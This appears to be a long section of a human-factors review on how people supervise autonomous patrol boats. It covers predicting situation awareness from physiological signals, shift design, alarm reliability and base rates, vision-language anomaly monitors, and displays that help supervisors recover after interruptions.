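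Sensors on the supervisor's body might tell these two cases apart. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried something harder: estimating how much a person knows about the situation. (The second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Thirty-one participants, 24 of whom had some experience with aircraft, flight simulators or aerospace displays, completed a 24-minute simulation in which they watched gauges, managed fuel, answered the radio and took over from an autopilot when it failed. The researchers measured brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals at the scalp, and with a light-based measure of blood oxygen. They also recorded eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and the electrical conductance of the skin.

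About every two minutes, the simulation stopped, the screen went blank and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). The researchers then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals, and tested them on data they held back. They measured success by Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

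| What the model predicted | One model with all the signals | Six single-sensor models combined | EEG and eye tracking combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total awareness | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals carry some information. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the recordings, none of the 50 shuffled versions did as well. It also helps that two sensors performed about as well as six on most measures. But even the best result explains less than half of the variation in awareness, and comprehension, which a supervisor needs to decide whether to veto, was hard to predict. Smith and colleagues say the models may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

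The test was also easier than a control room would be. The models were built and tested on data from the same participants, so the results do not show how well a model would work on a new person. Each score was an average over three neighbouring periods, so a score in the test data could share answers with one in the training data, which probably made the results look better than they should. The participants were also not bored, since they dealt with at least nine events in every two minutes or so. The EEG electrodes took a long time to fit, and movement disturbs the signal, so a supervisor who gets up to stretch would spoil the reading.

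Smith and colleagues discuss a system that could respond to such estimates by giving people more to do as their awareness declines, but might have to take tasks away when awareness falls critically low. Near that critical level, an error in the estimate could lead the system to give control of a boat to someone who has no idea where it is. With estimates this rough, milder responses are safer, such as a prompt, a call to a colleague or a longer veto window.

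Other current research still relies on people's ratings of their own awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 postgraduates and research staff monitor simulated cars and drones. A vest that vibrated on the side of an approaching hazard raised these ratings without raising reported workload. But, as they note, an earlier comparison found that such ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge, and a supervisor who has lost track without realising it will feel confident. Their trials also began about ten seconds before the hazard zone, which is too little time for anyone's attention to drift.

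### Shifts, selection and rehearsal

Commanders can change shift lengths now, without any sensors. In Hart's experiment, full attention had fallen significantly by the second hour, while real missions with uncrewed aircraft last 8 to 12 hours. Mackworth found that people's detection did not decline when they alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest. His task was far simpler than supervising vehicles, so the half-hour interval can't be applied directly to control rooms, but his result suggests that cutting a shift from twelve hours to eight would do little for vigilance.

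Frequent rotation takes more staff time, because every new supervisor arrives without situation awareness and has to build it, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before each shift. If a supervisor of boats needs fifteen minutes to catch up, half-hour watches put two people at the desk half the time. Longer watches with a second person in the room may be a better compromise, if the two agree on who is looking at the screen. Company can keep one person alert but distract another, as in the political argument.

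Another option is to choose people who tolerate boredom, but there is little evidence to guide the choice. Hart reports that people who often played video games were slower to destroy hostile targets, and suggests that games had accustomed them to constant stimulation. Six of her eight top performers did not play often, but neither did two thirds of the whole group, so this is weak evidence that frequent play hurts performance. Among the nine students in the later experiment, scores on a boredom-proneness questionnaire did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

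Rehearsing failures has firmer support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. Training for the boats' supervisors would have to include missed contacts and false positions as well as correct alarms, since people cannot learn to look for failures that raise no alarm from drills that always begin with one.

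Rehearsal can also continue during the watch. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards, so that screeners regularly have something to find and managers can see who is missing it. A control room could similarly insert simulated contacts to give the supervisor practice with her own displays when her attention is most likely to have lapsed. Unlike luggage, an armed boat may not wait while someone checks whether a threat is real, so the simulated contacts must never reach the boats' own software and must disappear at once when a real alert arrives. Even then, a supervisor who has seen many drills may mistake a real contact for a simulated one and let the veto window close.

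## How the system detects an anomaly and alerts the supervisor

A supervisor who has turned to her report relies on the boats to alert her to problems. They have to detect those problems first, which is hard because the fault that causes a problem may also affect the software that should report it. Even so, a 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships requires a ship to detect when it has left the conditions its designers intended, enter a fallback state and notify the operator, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025).

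### Triggers and what they miss

Designers have five main kinds of trigger to choose from.

| Trigger | Example on a patrol boat | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reading passes a limit | The engine is too hot | Faults within the limits, and anything without a sensor |
| Sensors disagree | Satellite position and radar are 200 metres apart | Errors that affect both sensors alike |
| A forecast shows the plan failing | The route will pass too close to a ferry | Whatever the forecast leaves out, such as a ferry about to turn |
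| An input is unlike the training data | The camera shows ice, and no training image did | Dangerous scenes that look ordinary |
| The model's confidence is low | A contact is 55% likely to be a fishing boat | Confident mistakes |

A limit only helps if the designer sets it on the right quantity. For boat 2's damaged rudder, the right quantity would have been how long the rudder had been off centre, not the boat's distance from its route.

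Comparing sensors can reveal a fault that no single reading shows, as it did on boat 1. But an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can make two satellite receivers report the same wrong position, so the system needs to compare sensors that fail for different reasons.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two forecasts used in American air traffic control. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading, and warns controllers two or three minutes before two aircraft would come too close. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and forecasts up to 20 minutes ahead. This gives controllers more time to respond, but aircraft are also more likely to depart from their predicted paths over the longer period. Controllers generally thought that Conflict Probe produced too many false or nuisance alerts.

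The last two triggers are for software trained on examples, such as the classifier that identifies threats. Nobody can simply list the conditions in which such software works because, as Christensen and colleagues note, they are implicit in its training data. Low confidence is a poor sign that the software is outside those conditions. A classifier trained on five kinds of vessel has to divide its confidence among those five, so it may label a drifting shipping container a fishing boat with 97% confidence. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input is from the training examples, regardless of the classifier's label. It would probably flag the container, but it might also flag a fishing boat with unusual paint. It might also miss a hostile boat that looks like a pilot's launch, and an enemy has every reason to make its boats look ordinary.

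A failure is silent when the system does not detect or report it. This can happen because no trigger covers the failure, because it stays below the threshold, or because the trigger depends on the part that has failed. The alert can also be lost in transmission. A supervisor who hears nothing from a boat cannot tell whether it has nothing to report or its monitoring software has crashed, so designers often have a vehicle send a regular message that it is working, and sound an alarm when the messages stop. This reveals a crashed monitor or a broken link, but not a working monitor that is checking for the wrong conditions.

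The veto form is less prone to silent failures. Boat 3 announces every interception, right or wrong, so a confident misclassification still reaches the supervisor if it leads to an action. But if the software misclassifies a hostile boat as a fishing vessel, it takes no action and announces nothing.

### How many alerts are real

With most triggers, the system raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, distinguishes four possible outcomes. If there is an anomaly, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there isn't, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms.

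The chance that an alert is real depends on three numbers. The base rate p is the share of checks on which there really is an anomaly. The hit rate H is the share of anomalies that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of normal checks that raise one. Then:

chance that an alert is real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The proportion of alerts that are real is the number of real alerts divided by the total number of alerts. Suppose one check in 1,000 contains an anomaly, and the detector catches 99% of anomalies but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it would catch 99 of the 100 anomalies and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alerts would be real, even though it would be right on 99% of checks.

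If anomalies were ten times as common, half of the same detector's alerts would be real. In a laboratory test where one image in ten shows an anomaly, 92% would be real. A detector that does well in such a test can therefore give mostly false alerts on a quiet patrol, where anomalies are rare.

A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. The table below shows how the detector in the example would perform at three thresholds, over 100,000 checks with 100 anomalies. The scores for normal and abnormal checks are assumed to follow two bell curves of the same width.

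| Threshold | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | nearly all 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes about 900 false alarms but causes the system to miss five more anomalies. This is probably worthwhile for an overheating engine, but it may not be for a possible collision. The designer can also make the system wait for several abnormal checks in a row, which filters out brief glitches but delays the alert by seconds that the supervisor may need.

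### What false alarms and misses do to people

In practice, people adjust to an alarm's errors, but the calculation assumes that the supervisor responds to every alert in the same way. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not intervening while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

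In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 undergraduates keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while checking whether a deliberately awkward gauge had left its safe range. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on only 60% of trials. One gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

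People with no alarm took an average of 0.8 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. The miss-prone alarm made little difference (0.9 seconds), but people with the alarm prone to false alarms took 1.9 seconds and were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no alarm.

As the theory predicted, when the miss-prone alarm did sound, participants responded as quickly as they did to the perfect one. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Participants using the alarm prone to false alarms were worse at the joystick task even while it was silent, apparently because they were still checking the gauge, although silence from that alarm always meant that the gauge was fine. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already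 reported eye-tracking evidence that pointed the same way. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the alarm as a whole.

Some researchers conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but other experiments contradict this. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, found no such difference when participants screened simulated baggage with an aid that was right 95% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots with an alarm for conflicting air traffic and found that systems prone to misses hurt performance.

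The 2006 result may not carry over to a control room, because the participants had the gauge in front of them and caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm missed. A supervisor who is writing a report isn't watching the raw data, so if the alarm misses an anomaly on boat 1, she may not find out until the boat has run aground. False alarms probably do more harm than misses when people are watching the raw data anyway, and less when they have stopped.

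If an alarm is wrong often enough, people do better without it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed the experiments published by then and put this threshold at about 70% correct. A more formal analysis of 12 studies by Rein and colleagues, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, put it at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, so the often-quoted threshold is a rough one. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, even a miss-prone alarm with a reliability of 69% helped people with the monitoring task, but it also took more of their attention and they did worse on another task.

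A threshold in percent correct is of little use for rare events, though. With one anomaly in 1,000 checks, an alarm that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their threshold to Conflict Probe. The program passed easily if they credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and failed if they credited it for none. They thought the share of alerts that are real would be a more meaningful measure, but the 12 studies showed no reliable relation between that share and how much the aid helped.

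The share of alerts that are real affects how people respond to them. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people acted on alarms without checking them more often when more of the alarms were real, and that they checked the automation's advice more often when the automation was worse. Checking is the right response to an alert that has a 9% chance of being real, but a supervisor with twenty seconds to veto has little time to do it.

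The supervisor will also receive several kinds of alerts, some more reliable than others. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, suggest that people may judge each aid separately or form a single opinion of the whole system. If the supervisor forms a single opinion, an oversensitive engine alarm will make her slower to believe a reliable collision alarm.

### Alarms that state their own likelihood

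A graded or likelihood alarm shows how likely an alert is to be real. The detector in the table could use two of its thresholds at once. About half of the 194 alerts above the high threshold would be real, and these could sound a tone. The other 904 alerts above the middle threshold would include only five real anomalies, so they could go on a silent list for the supervisor to read when she has time. With a single threshold, the designer would have to either sound all 1,098 alerts or drop the five anomalies.

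The evidence that people benefit from alarms with more than two stages is mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite studies in which three-stage alarms led to better decisions than two-stage ones. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) considered whether a fourth stage would help further, or whether people would simplify by responding to two of the stages in the same way. Wickens and Colcombe found that three levels were no better than two for their student pilots. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people did about equally well with graded and ungraded advice, and fell well short of the best possible use of either.

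In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ordinary version of the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases. At 70% reliability, "Danger" was right half the time in the ordinary version and 69% of the time in the graded version, where "Warning" was right 41% of the time.

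The extra information made no significant difference at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90% it made people's performance worse, and they did less well than the aid would have done alone. Perhaps the two uncertain labels led them to overrule an aid that was usually right. There were six people at each level of reliability, so the result could easily be an accident of who took part. Schuler found that likelihood information helped people adjust to an alarm slightly faster.

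The grades could reduce how often a tone interrupts the supervisor, even if they do not improve each decision. But the stated likelihoods have to be right, and they depend on the base rate. A figure from peacetime harbour patrols would be wrong on the first day of a war, when real threats become more common and jamming sets off more false alarms.

### How well learned systems detect unfamiliar situations

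Older collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds. It can steer round a buoy, but it cannot take into account that a flag on the buoy means there are divers below. Christensen and colleagues tried to solve this problem with vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Their system has a fast monitor that raises the alert and a slower stage that chooses a cautious manoeuvre to follow until a human takes over.

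The monitor uses a vision-language model to describe the camera image in one sentence about hazards and navigation. Another program converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with those of 1,000 ordinary scenes and raises an alert if it differs too much from even the closest one. The researchers set the threshold for this difference so that about 95% of the ordinary scenes would not trigger an alert.

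The researchers tested the monitor on 100 ordinary images and ten edited to show anomalies, such as a burning dock or floating containers. It caught all ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. With only ten anomalies tested, the true hit rate could still be only about 70%. Even with a perfect hit rate, the formula gives a 2.4% chance that an alert is real if one image in 1,000 shows an anomaly. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds, so one boat would produce between 72 and 144 false alarms an hour. Many would come in runs because successive images look alike. Merging these runs would reduce the number, but it would still be far too many for someone responsible for four boats.

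After an alert, the second stage gives a model the camera image, marked with up to 15 numbered paths across open water. The model chooses a path or has the boat hold its position, and briefly explains the choice. If the model takes too long or gives an unusable answer, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator.

The researchers tested various models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. An image generator had added the fires and signs to real photographs. Another AI model graded the models' descriptions against short answers written by people. GPT-5 at its slowest setting scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for a supervisor with a short veto window.

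The models did worst on small objects. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% were in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% for fires. Some poor answers gave sensible advice, such as to slow down, without identifying the hazard. A supervisor who read one could easily think the system had spotted the divers. The monitor has a similar weakness, because it cannot raise an alert about a flag that is missing from the one-sentence description. Its ten test images are little help in judging this weakness, because the examples the researchers give are large, obvious hazards.

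Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. In 68% of scenes, the best model picked a path that most human raters found acceptable, compared with 50% for always taking the rightmost path and 45% for holding position. The margins of error overlap because there were only 40 scenes.

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times on a real boat, with a diver's flag as the hazard. The handover worked each time, but the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The researchers had raised the alerts by hand, so the trial does not show whether the boat would have raised one itself. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may read small flags better. To find out whether such a monitor is fit for a long patrol, someone would have to run it through many hours of ordinary sailing and count the false alarms.

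### Sound, touch and several alerts at once

A supervisor who is looking away from the screen will miss a flashing symbol but can still hear a sound. The sound also interrupts whatever she is doing. Dixon and colleagues suspect this is one reason false alarms disrupted the joystick task, and Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence that sounds distracted pilots from their other work.

Vibration, like sound, doesn't depend on where the supervisor is looking, and in a shared control room it alerts only the person who needs to respond. In a 1999 experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter, pilots noticed unexpected changes in their autopilot more reliably with a vibrating wristband than with the display alone. But the supervisor has to be wearing the device, so vibration should back up a sound, not replace it.

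Sounds can also convey urgency. In the early 1990s, Judy Edworthy and her colleagues found that people hear faster and higher-pitched warnings as more urgent. For a supervisor of several boats, a warning's urgency should depend mainly on the time left to act. A veto window that closes in twenty seconds needs a more urgent sound than an engine fault that will stop a boat in an hour, even if the engine fault is more certain. The words that come with the sound matter too, because she starts to rebuild her awareness from them.

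A single cause can set off many alerts. In the first minutes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. An enemy who jams satellite signals could set off many alerts from the patrol boats in the same way. Each boat might report that it had lost its position, that its sensors disagreed, that it could not confirm its route and that its clock was drifting. The supervisor would get sixteen alerts from four boats, in addition to the queues that build up when many vehicles have separate problems.

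Software can group these alerts into one message, for example that all four boats lost satellite positioning at 14:02. This saves her from working out the pattern herself, but the software may misidentify the cause or include an unrelated fault. If boat 2's rudder sticks a minute later, its departure from the route will look like another effect of the lost satellite signals. The message should list the alerts it covers, and any alert that lost signals cannot explain, such as a rudder that does not respond, should sound separately.

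## How a supervisor regains awareness, and displays that speed it up

When the tone makes the supervisor of the boats look up from her report, she has to rebuild the understanding of the situation that she lost while writing. Researchers call this situation awareness recovery. She has to learn what has changed as well as remember what she was doing, because the boats and everything around them have kept moving. The delay between returning to a task and acting on it effectively is called the resumption lag.

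### The stages of recovery

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery into four stages. The first comes before the absence, when people can finish the step they are on or leave themselves a note. When they return, they reorient by recalling what they were trying to do and how far they had got. Then they look for what has changed. Finally, they work out what the changes mean and choose a response. Their 2008 framework, as van der Kleij and colleagues describe it, instead starts with noticing changes while still on watch and ends with finding the changes that happened during the absence.

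The 2006 version fits the boat 3 example better because it includes the judgment that the veto depends on. Before turning to her report, the supervisor could have noted which vessels were near the patrol line. When the tone sounds, she has to remember that boat 3 guards the harbour entrance and that pilots go out at this hour. She then has to find out that the contact appeared four minutes ago beside the pilot station. She can then judge that it is probably a pilot's launch and stop the interception. If she forgets about the pilots, she may find every change on the map and still let the interception continue.

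The first stage depends on people knowing they are about to look away. The psychologists Altmann and Trafton found that people resumed a task sooner if they had a moment to prepare before leaving it. A supervisor whose mind wanders gets no such moment, so she doesn't note where she left off.

### Remembering or starting again

In 2002 Altmann and Trafton proposed memory for goals, a model of the reorientation stage. Each goal in a person's memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. An interrupted goal loses activation over time, so it is harder to recall after a longer absence. Rehearsing the goal slows this decay. A cue can also bring the goal back if the cue was in view when the person stopped and is still there when they return. In a monitoring job, each thing to watch is a separate sub-goal, so a supervisor who attends to one boat lets her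 goals for the other three fade.

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues looked for signs of this process in two experiments (*Situation awareness recovery*, 2014). In the first, participants watched short videos of someone supervising a system, then answered questions about the situation, some of them after an interruption. In the second, participants guided vehicles to targets themselves, and some were interrupted by a visual search task in another part of the screen. People who were recovering looked at more objects, spent less time on each and more often returned to objects they had already looked at. They also took longer to resume the task. The researchers propose that people scan widely to make up for decayed memories and that familiar objects remind them of their earlier goals. *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, an earlier study by Gartenberg, McCurry and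 Trafton, also found a distinctive pattern of eye movements during recovery, in people controlling several uncrewed aircraft.

But someone building a new picture from nothing would also scan widely. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dario Salvucci argued that people returning to a complex task mostly reconstruct the situation, because a single memory could not hold enough of it. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues favour this explanation in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015). They had 62 students defend a simulated warship against aircraft, with a 24-second interruption in half of the scenarios. Participants without a decision aid resumed fastest, although only 49% of their first looks returned to the part of the screen they had been viewing before the interruption. Participants with a decision aid resumed more slowly, although 64%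 of first looks returned there with one aid and 79% with the other. Returning to the same place evidently did not help much, probably because the aircraft there had moved. The comparison isn't a clean test of memory, since the groups also had different displays.

The two explanations call for different displays. If recovery depends on memory, the display should preserve cues, such as a marker on the last boat the supervisor dealt with. If it depends on reconstruction, the display should show the boat's current state and recent history. After fifteen minutes, her memory of where the contacts were is nearly useless, so reconstruction probably matters more for the map. Her intentions can stay relevant for longer. If she has told boat 4 to stay north of a dredger, that instruction still applies however far the boats have moved, and a line of text beside the boat would save her from remembering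 it.

Automation can also weaken the cues described in the memory account. According to van der Kleij and colleagues, Squire and Parasuraman found in 2010 that resumption lags were longer under higher levels of automation. People who leave the details to the system have less to compare the new situation with when they return.

### Change blindness

Finding what changed is harder than most people expect. In the standard demonstration, people see a picture, a brief blank screen and then the same picture with one prominent thing altered. They may take a long time to find even a large difference, which psychologists call change blindness. Without the blank screen, the sudden movement would draw the eye to the right place. Being away from the display has the same effect as the blank screen, because the movement is over by the time the person looks back.

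Without that movement, people have to find the change by comparing what they see with what they remember, and they remember few details of a scene. The comparison is harder on a map of moving contacts. If three fishing boats were west of the patrol line and three are now somewhere else, the supervisor has to work out which is which before she can tell what any of them has done. St. John and Smallman think this may be nearly impossible when there are many similar symbols and the supervisor has been away for a long time.

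In 2000 Daniel Levin and his colleagues found that people also greatly overestimate their ability to notice changes, a mistake they named "change blindness blindness". A supervisor who looks at the map and sees nothing odd may therefore conclude that nothing has happened. In a 2003 experiment by St. John and Smallman, participants underestimated both how hard it was to find changes and how much an automatic aid would help them. Asking supervisors which aid they would like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

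### Five displays compared

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared ways of helping people find changes. Thirty-five people from the general public, local universities and the researchers' own company watched a simulated airspace around a warship. About 50 aircraft moved slowly across the map, and participants had to report any "significant" change by clicking on the aircraft and then on what had changed. About half of these changes were aircraft crossing a ring 75, 50 or 25 miles from the ship. These crossings were the easiest changes to infer afterwards. A quarter of the changes were new aircraft, and the rest included sudden drops in altitude, increases in speed and turns towards the ship.

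Each participant completed three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds, while the aircraft kept moving. One or two changes happened during each short interruption and five or six during each long one. A sound played ten seconds before the map returned so that participants could get ready.

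Each participant used one of five displays.

| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | Nothing | Slow reports and many missed changes |
| Plain replay | A button that replayed events since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | No clear benefit |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles and a "pop" sound for each change, during the replay only | Fewer misses than with no aid or plain replay |
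| Markers | Triangles and sounds as changes happened, with each triangle left in place until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors |
| Linked table | A row for each change, giving its time, the aircraft and a short description | Fastest reports, fewest errors and no misses |

Selecting a row in the table circled that aircraft on the map. People who used the table reported changes 57% faster than people with no aid. They were as quick with inconspicuous changes as with ring crossings, because the table showed both in the same way. The markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often had to guess, which led to errors.

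St. John and Smallman later reported that unaided participants missed as many as 48% of changes that happened during interruptions. These participants also missed 30% of changes that happened while they were watching, so watching the screen only partly solved the problem.

Across all five displays, people took 34% longer to report changes that happened during an interruption than changes they could have seen happen. With no aid, the averages were 23 and 17 seconds. For the table, St. John and colleagues give 10 seconds and one second, but the one-second figure is probably a misprint. One second is very little time for two clicks, and with these averages the table would have saved about three quarters of the time, not 57%. An average of about seven seconds would fit the overall result.

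Plain replay was worse than every other display, and worse than no aid, when the researchers separated ring crossings from other changes. In a simpler comparison of average response times, only the table's advantage was significant. Replay delayed participants while it ran, and they still had to spot each change themselves, at twenty times the speed. Yet they pressed the replay button about 30 times per scenario, or six times per interruption, and no less often in the last scenario than in the first. St. John and colleagues attribute this to "naïve realism", their term for the belief that a lifelike display must be useful.

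Replay would be even less suitable for boat 3, which the supervisor last looked at fifteen minutes ago. Replaying those fifteen minutes at twenty times normal speed would take 45 seconds, and her veto window would close before the replay was half finished.

The result for the table needs some caution because the participants' task was to report changes, and the table listed those changes. Participants did not have to decide whether an aircraft was hostile or what to do about it, so the experiment tested the third stage of recovery and barely tested the fourth. St. John and colleagues had also developed the table themselves, and they did not vary the reliability of the software that detected the changes. The software apparently caught every change, since nobody who used the table missed one.

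A real detector would miss some changes. If it caught nine in ten, and its misses were independent of each other, its list would be complete only 53% of the time after an absence with six changes. Someone searching without help and missing 48% of changes would find all six about 2% of the time, so even an imperfect list could be a great improvement. But a supervisor who gets used to a good list may stop searching the map and miss any change the list leaves out. The experiments on complacency make this likely, but the 2005 experiment could not show it.

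### Help that becomes a distraction

Van der Kleij and colleagues tested a simpler aid with the backup form of management by exception. Twenty-two students aged 18 to 28 supervised a simulated ship that a computer held in position with thrusters. The screen showed nine changing numbers, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. At the end of each scenario, an alarm sounded and the students had to choose one of six responses as quickly as possible, from "OK" to a full takeover or detaching the ship. They had learned rules for choosing and could consult them throughout.

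In half of the scenarios, participants spent about the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task that loaded their memory. In half, they also had change support, which placed an arrow beside any number that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds. The arrow stayed after the number settled. Each participant did three scenarios under each of the four combinations, with these average results:

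| Measure | No interruption, no support | No interruption, support | Interruption, no support | Interruption, support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Time to a correct response | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 26 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Reported effort, from 0 to 150 | 50 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 64% | 64% | 59% | 65% |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy to about the level of people who had watched continuously. Participants were only 2.5 seconds faster with the arrows, however, and this difference was significant only when tested for an improvement rather than for a change in either direction. They were still about nine seconds slower than people who had watched without a break or an aid.

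Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay with St. John and Smallman's stages, arguing that the arrows helped people find changes but not reorient. Another, simpler reason may be that people who had been watching could work out their answer before the alarm sounded, whereas those who returned had to read nine numbers first. An aid that groups the numbers by the problem they point to might save more time than one that restores the participant's train of thought, but the experiment did not test this.

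Without an interruption, the arrows had no benefit. Participants complained that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to attend to. The researchers conclude that the support raised workload in this condition, but the averages differ by only three points on a 150-point scale, and they do not report a direct test of that difference. The ten-point drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The complaints are reason enough to question leaving the aid on all the time, but the workload and accuracy results don't show that it did much harm.

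A display could instead show changes only when someone needs to catch up. St. John and Smallman had already come to a similar view. They wanted to keep change notices out of the way during normal watching by putting them in a table at the edge of the screen. But in an experiment on supervising a mission, people did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones were available on request. St. John and Smallman suggest that some extra clutter is worthwhile just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task.

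The system would then have to detect when the supervisor had been away. Van der Kleij and colleagues propose using the eye movements typical of recovery, but these begin only after she has started searching. An alert is an easier trigger. When boat 3 signals an interception, the display could show what has changed around boat 3 and leave the other boats' changes in the table.

### Event timelines for uncrewed aircraft and warships

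Later tools showed past events to people with more complicated jobs, and the results were less encouraging. In Scott, Mercier and colleagues' *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), nine students each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft. Six times in 35 minutes, they went to another room for about two minutes to do a map-search task. One group had no special aid. A second had a timeline of events with icons they could click to see the map as it was at that moment. A third had the same timeline and could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

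The researchers had good reason to expect the history to help. In one of the harder situations, a dangerous area appeared across an aircraft's route and moved south while the participant was away. The current map showed two ways around the area, but participants had to know it was moving south to tell that the northern route was better.

The aids made no significant difference to recovery time. People who had them reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without, but this was only a trend. The researchers also called an improvement in simple decisions significant, although its p-value of 0.102 was just above even the lenient threshold of 0.1 they had chosen. Complex decisions, where the history should have mattered most, showed no sign of greater accuracy. Participants thought the timeline had too many icons. They relied on the target and threat icons, and used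 the aircraft status icons mainly to fill in their reports.

Two years later, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, tested a timeline for a mission commander whose team used uncrewed aircraft to protect a convoy. Six of the 12 participants were training to be military officers. The timeline again had no significant overall effect on recovery time, decision accuracy or the convoy's safety. Officer trainees who had it took on average 25 seconds longer to recover than those who didn't, which is longer than boat 3's entire veto window. But with so few people in each group, one or two slow participants could account for much of that difference.

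Only two participants clicked on the timeline, which was on a tablet away from the large wall displays. Most relied on their memory of the map. Half of the participants also noted the time when they left, so they could check for messages that had arrived since. A system could do this for them by drawing a line in the message list to mark when they turned away.

The same research group later had a better result in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014). Participants again supervised a simulated team with uncrewed aircraft, and an interactive timeline made their recovery faster and more accurate. The earlier experiments were too small to rule out such a benefit, so the results do not really contradict each other. Together they suggest that the benefit depends on details such as where the timeline is and which events it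 includes.

Hodgetts and colleagues ran a larger, naval experiment and found that aids could do harm. Participants had to classify aircraft from five pieces of information, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fire missiles at them. One group had a table of changes much like the one from 2005, another had a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship, and a third had no aid. In earlier work with the same simulation, both aids had improved situation awareness.

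After the 24-second interruption, participants without an aid made their first click after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the table and 3.0 for those with the timeline. People can act before they have caught up, so the first click is only the start of recovery. Participants made decisions on each aircraft more slowly for at least the next 20 seconds, and there were signs that the slowdown lasted longer for those with an aid. Hodgetts and colleagues estimate that full recovery takes up to a minute.

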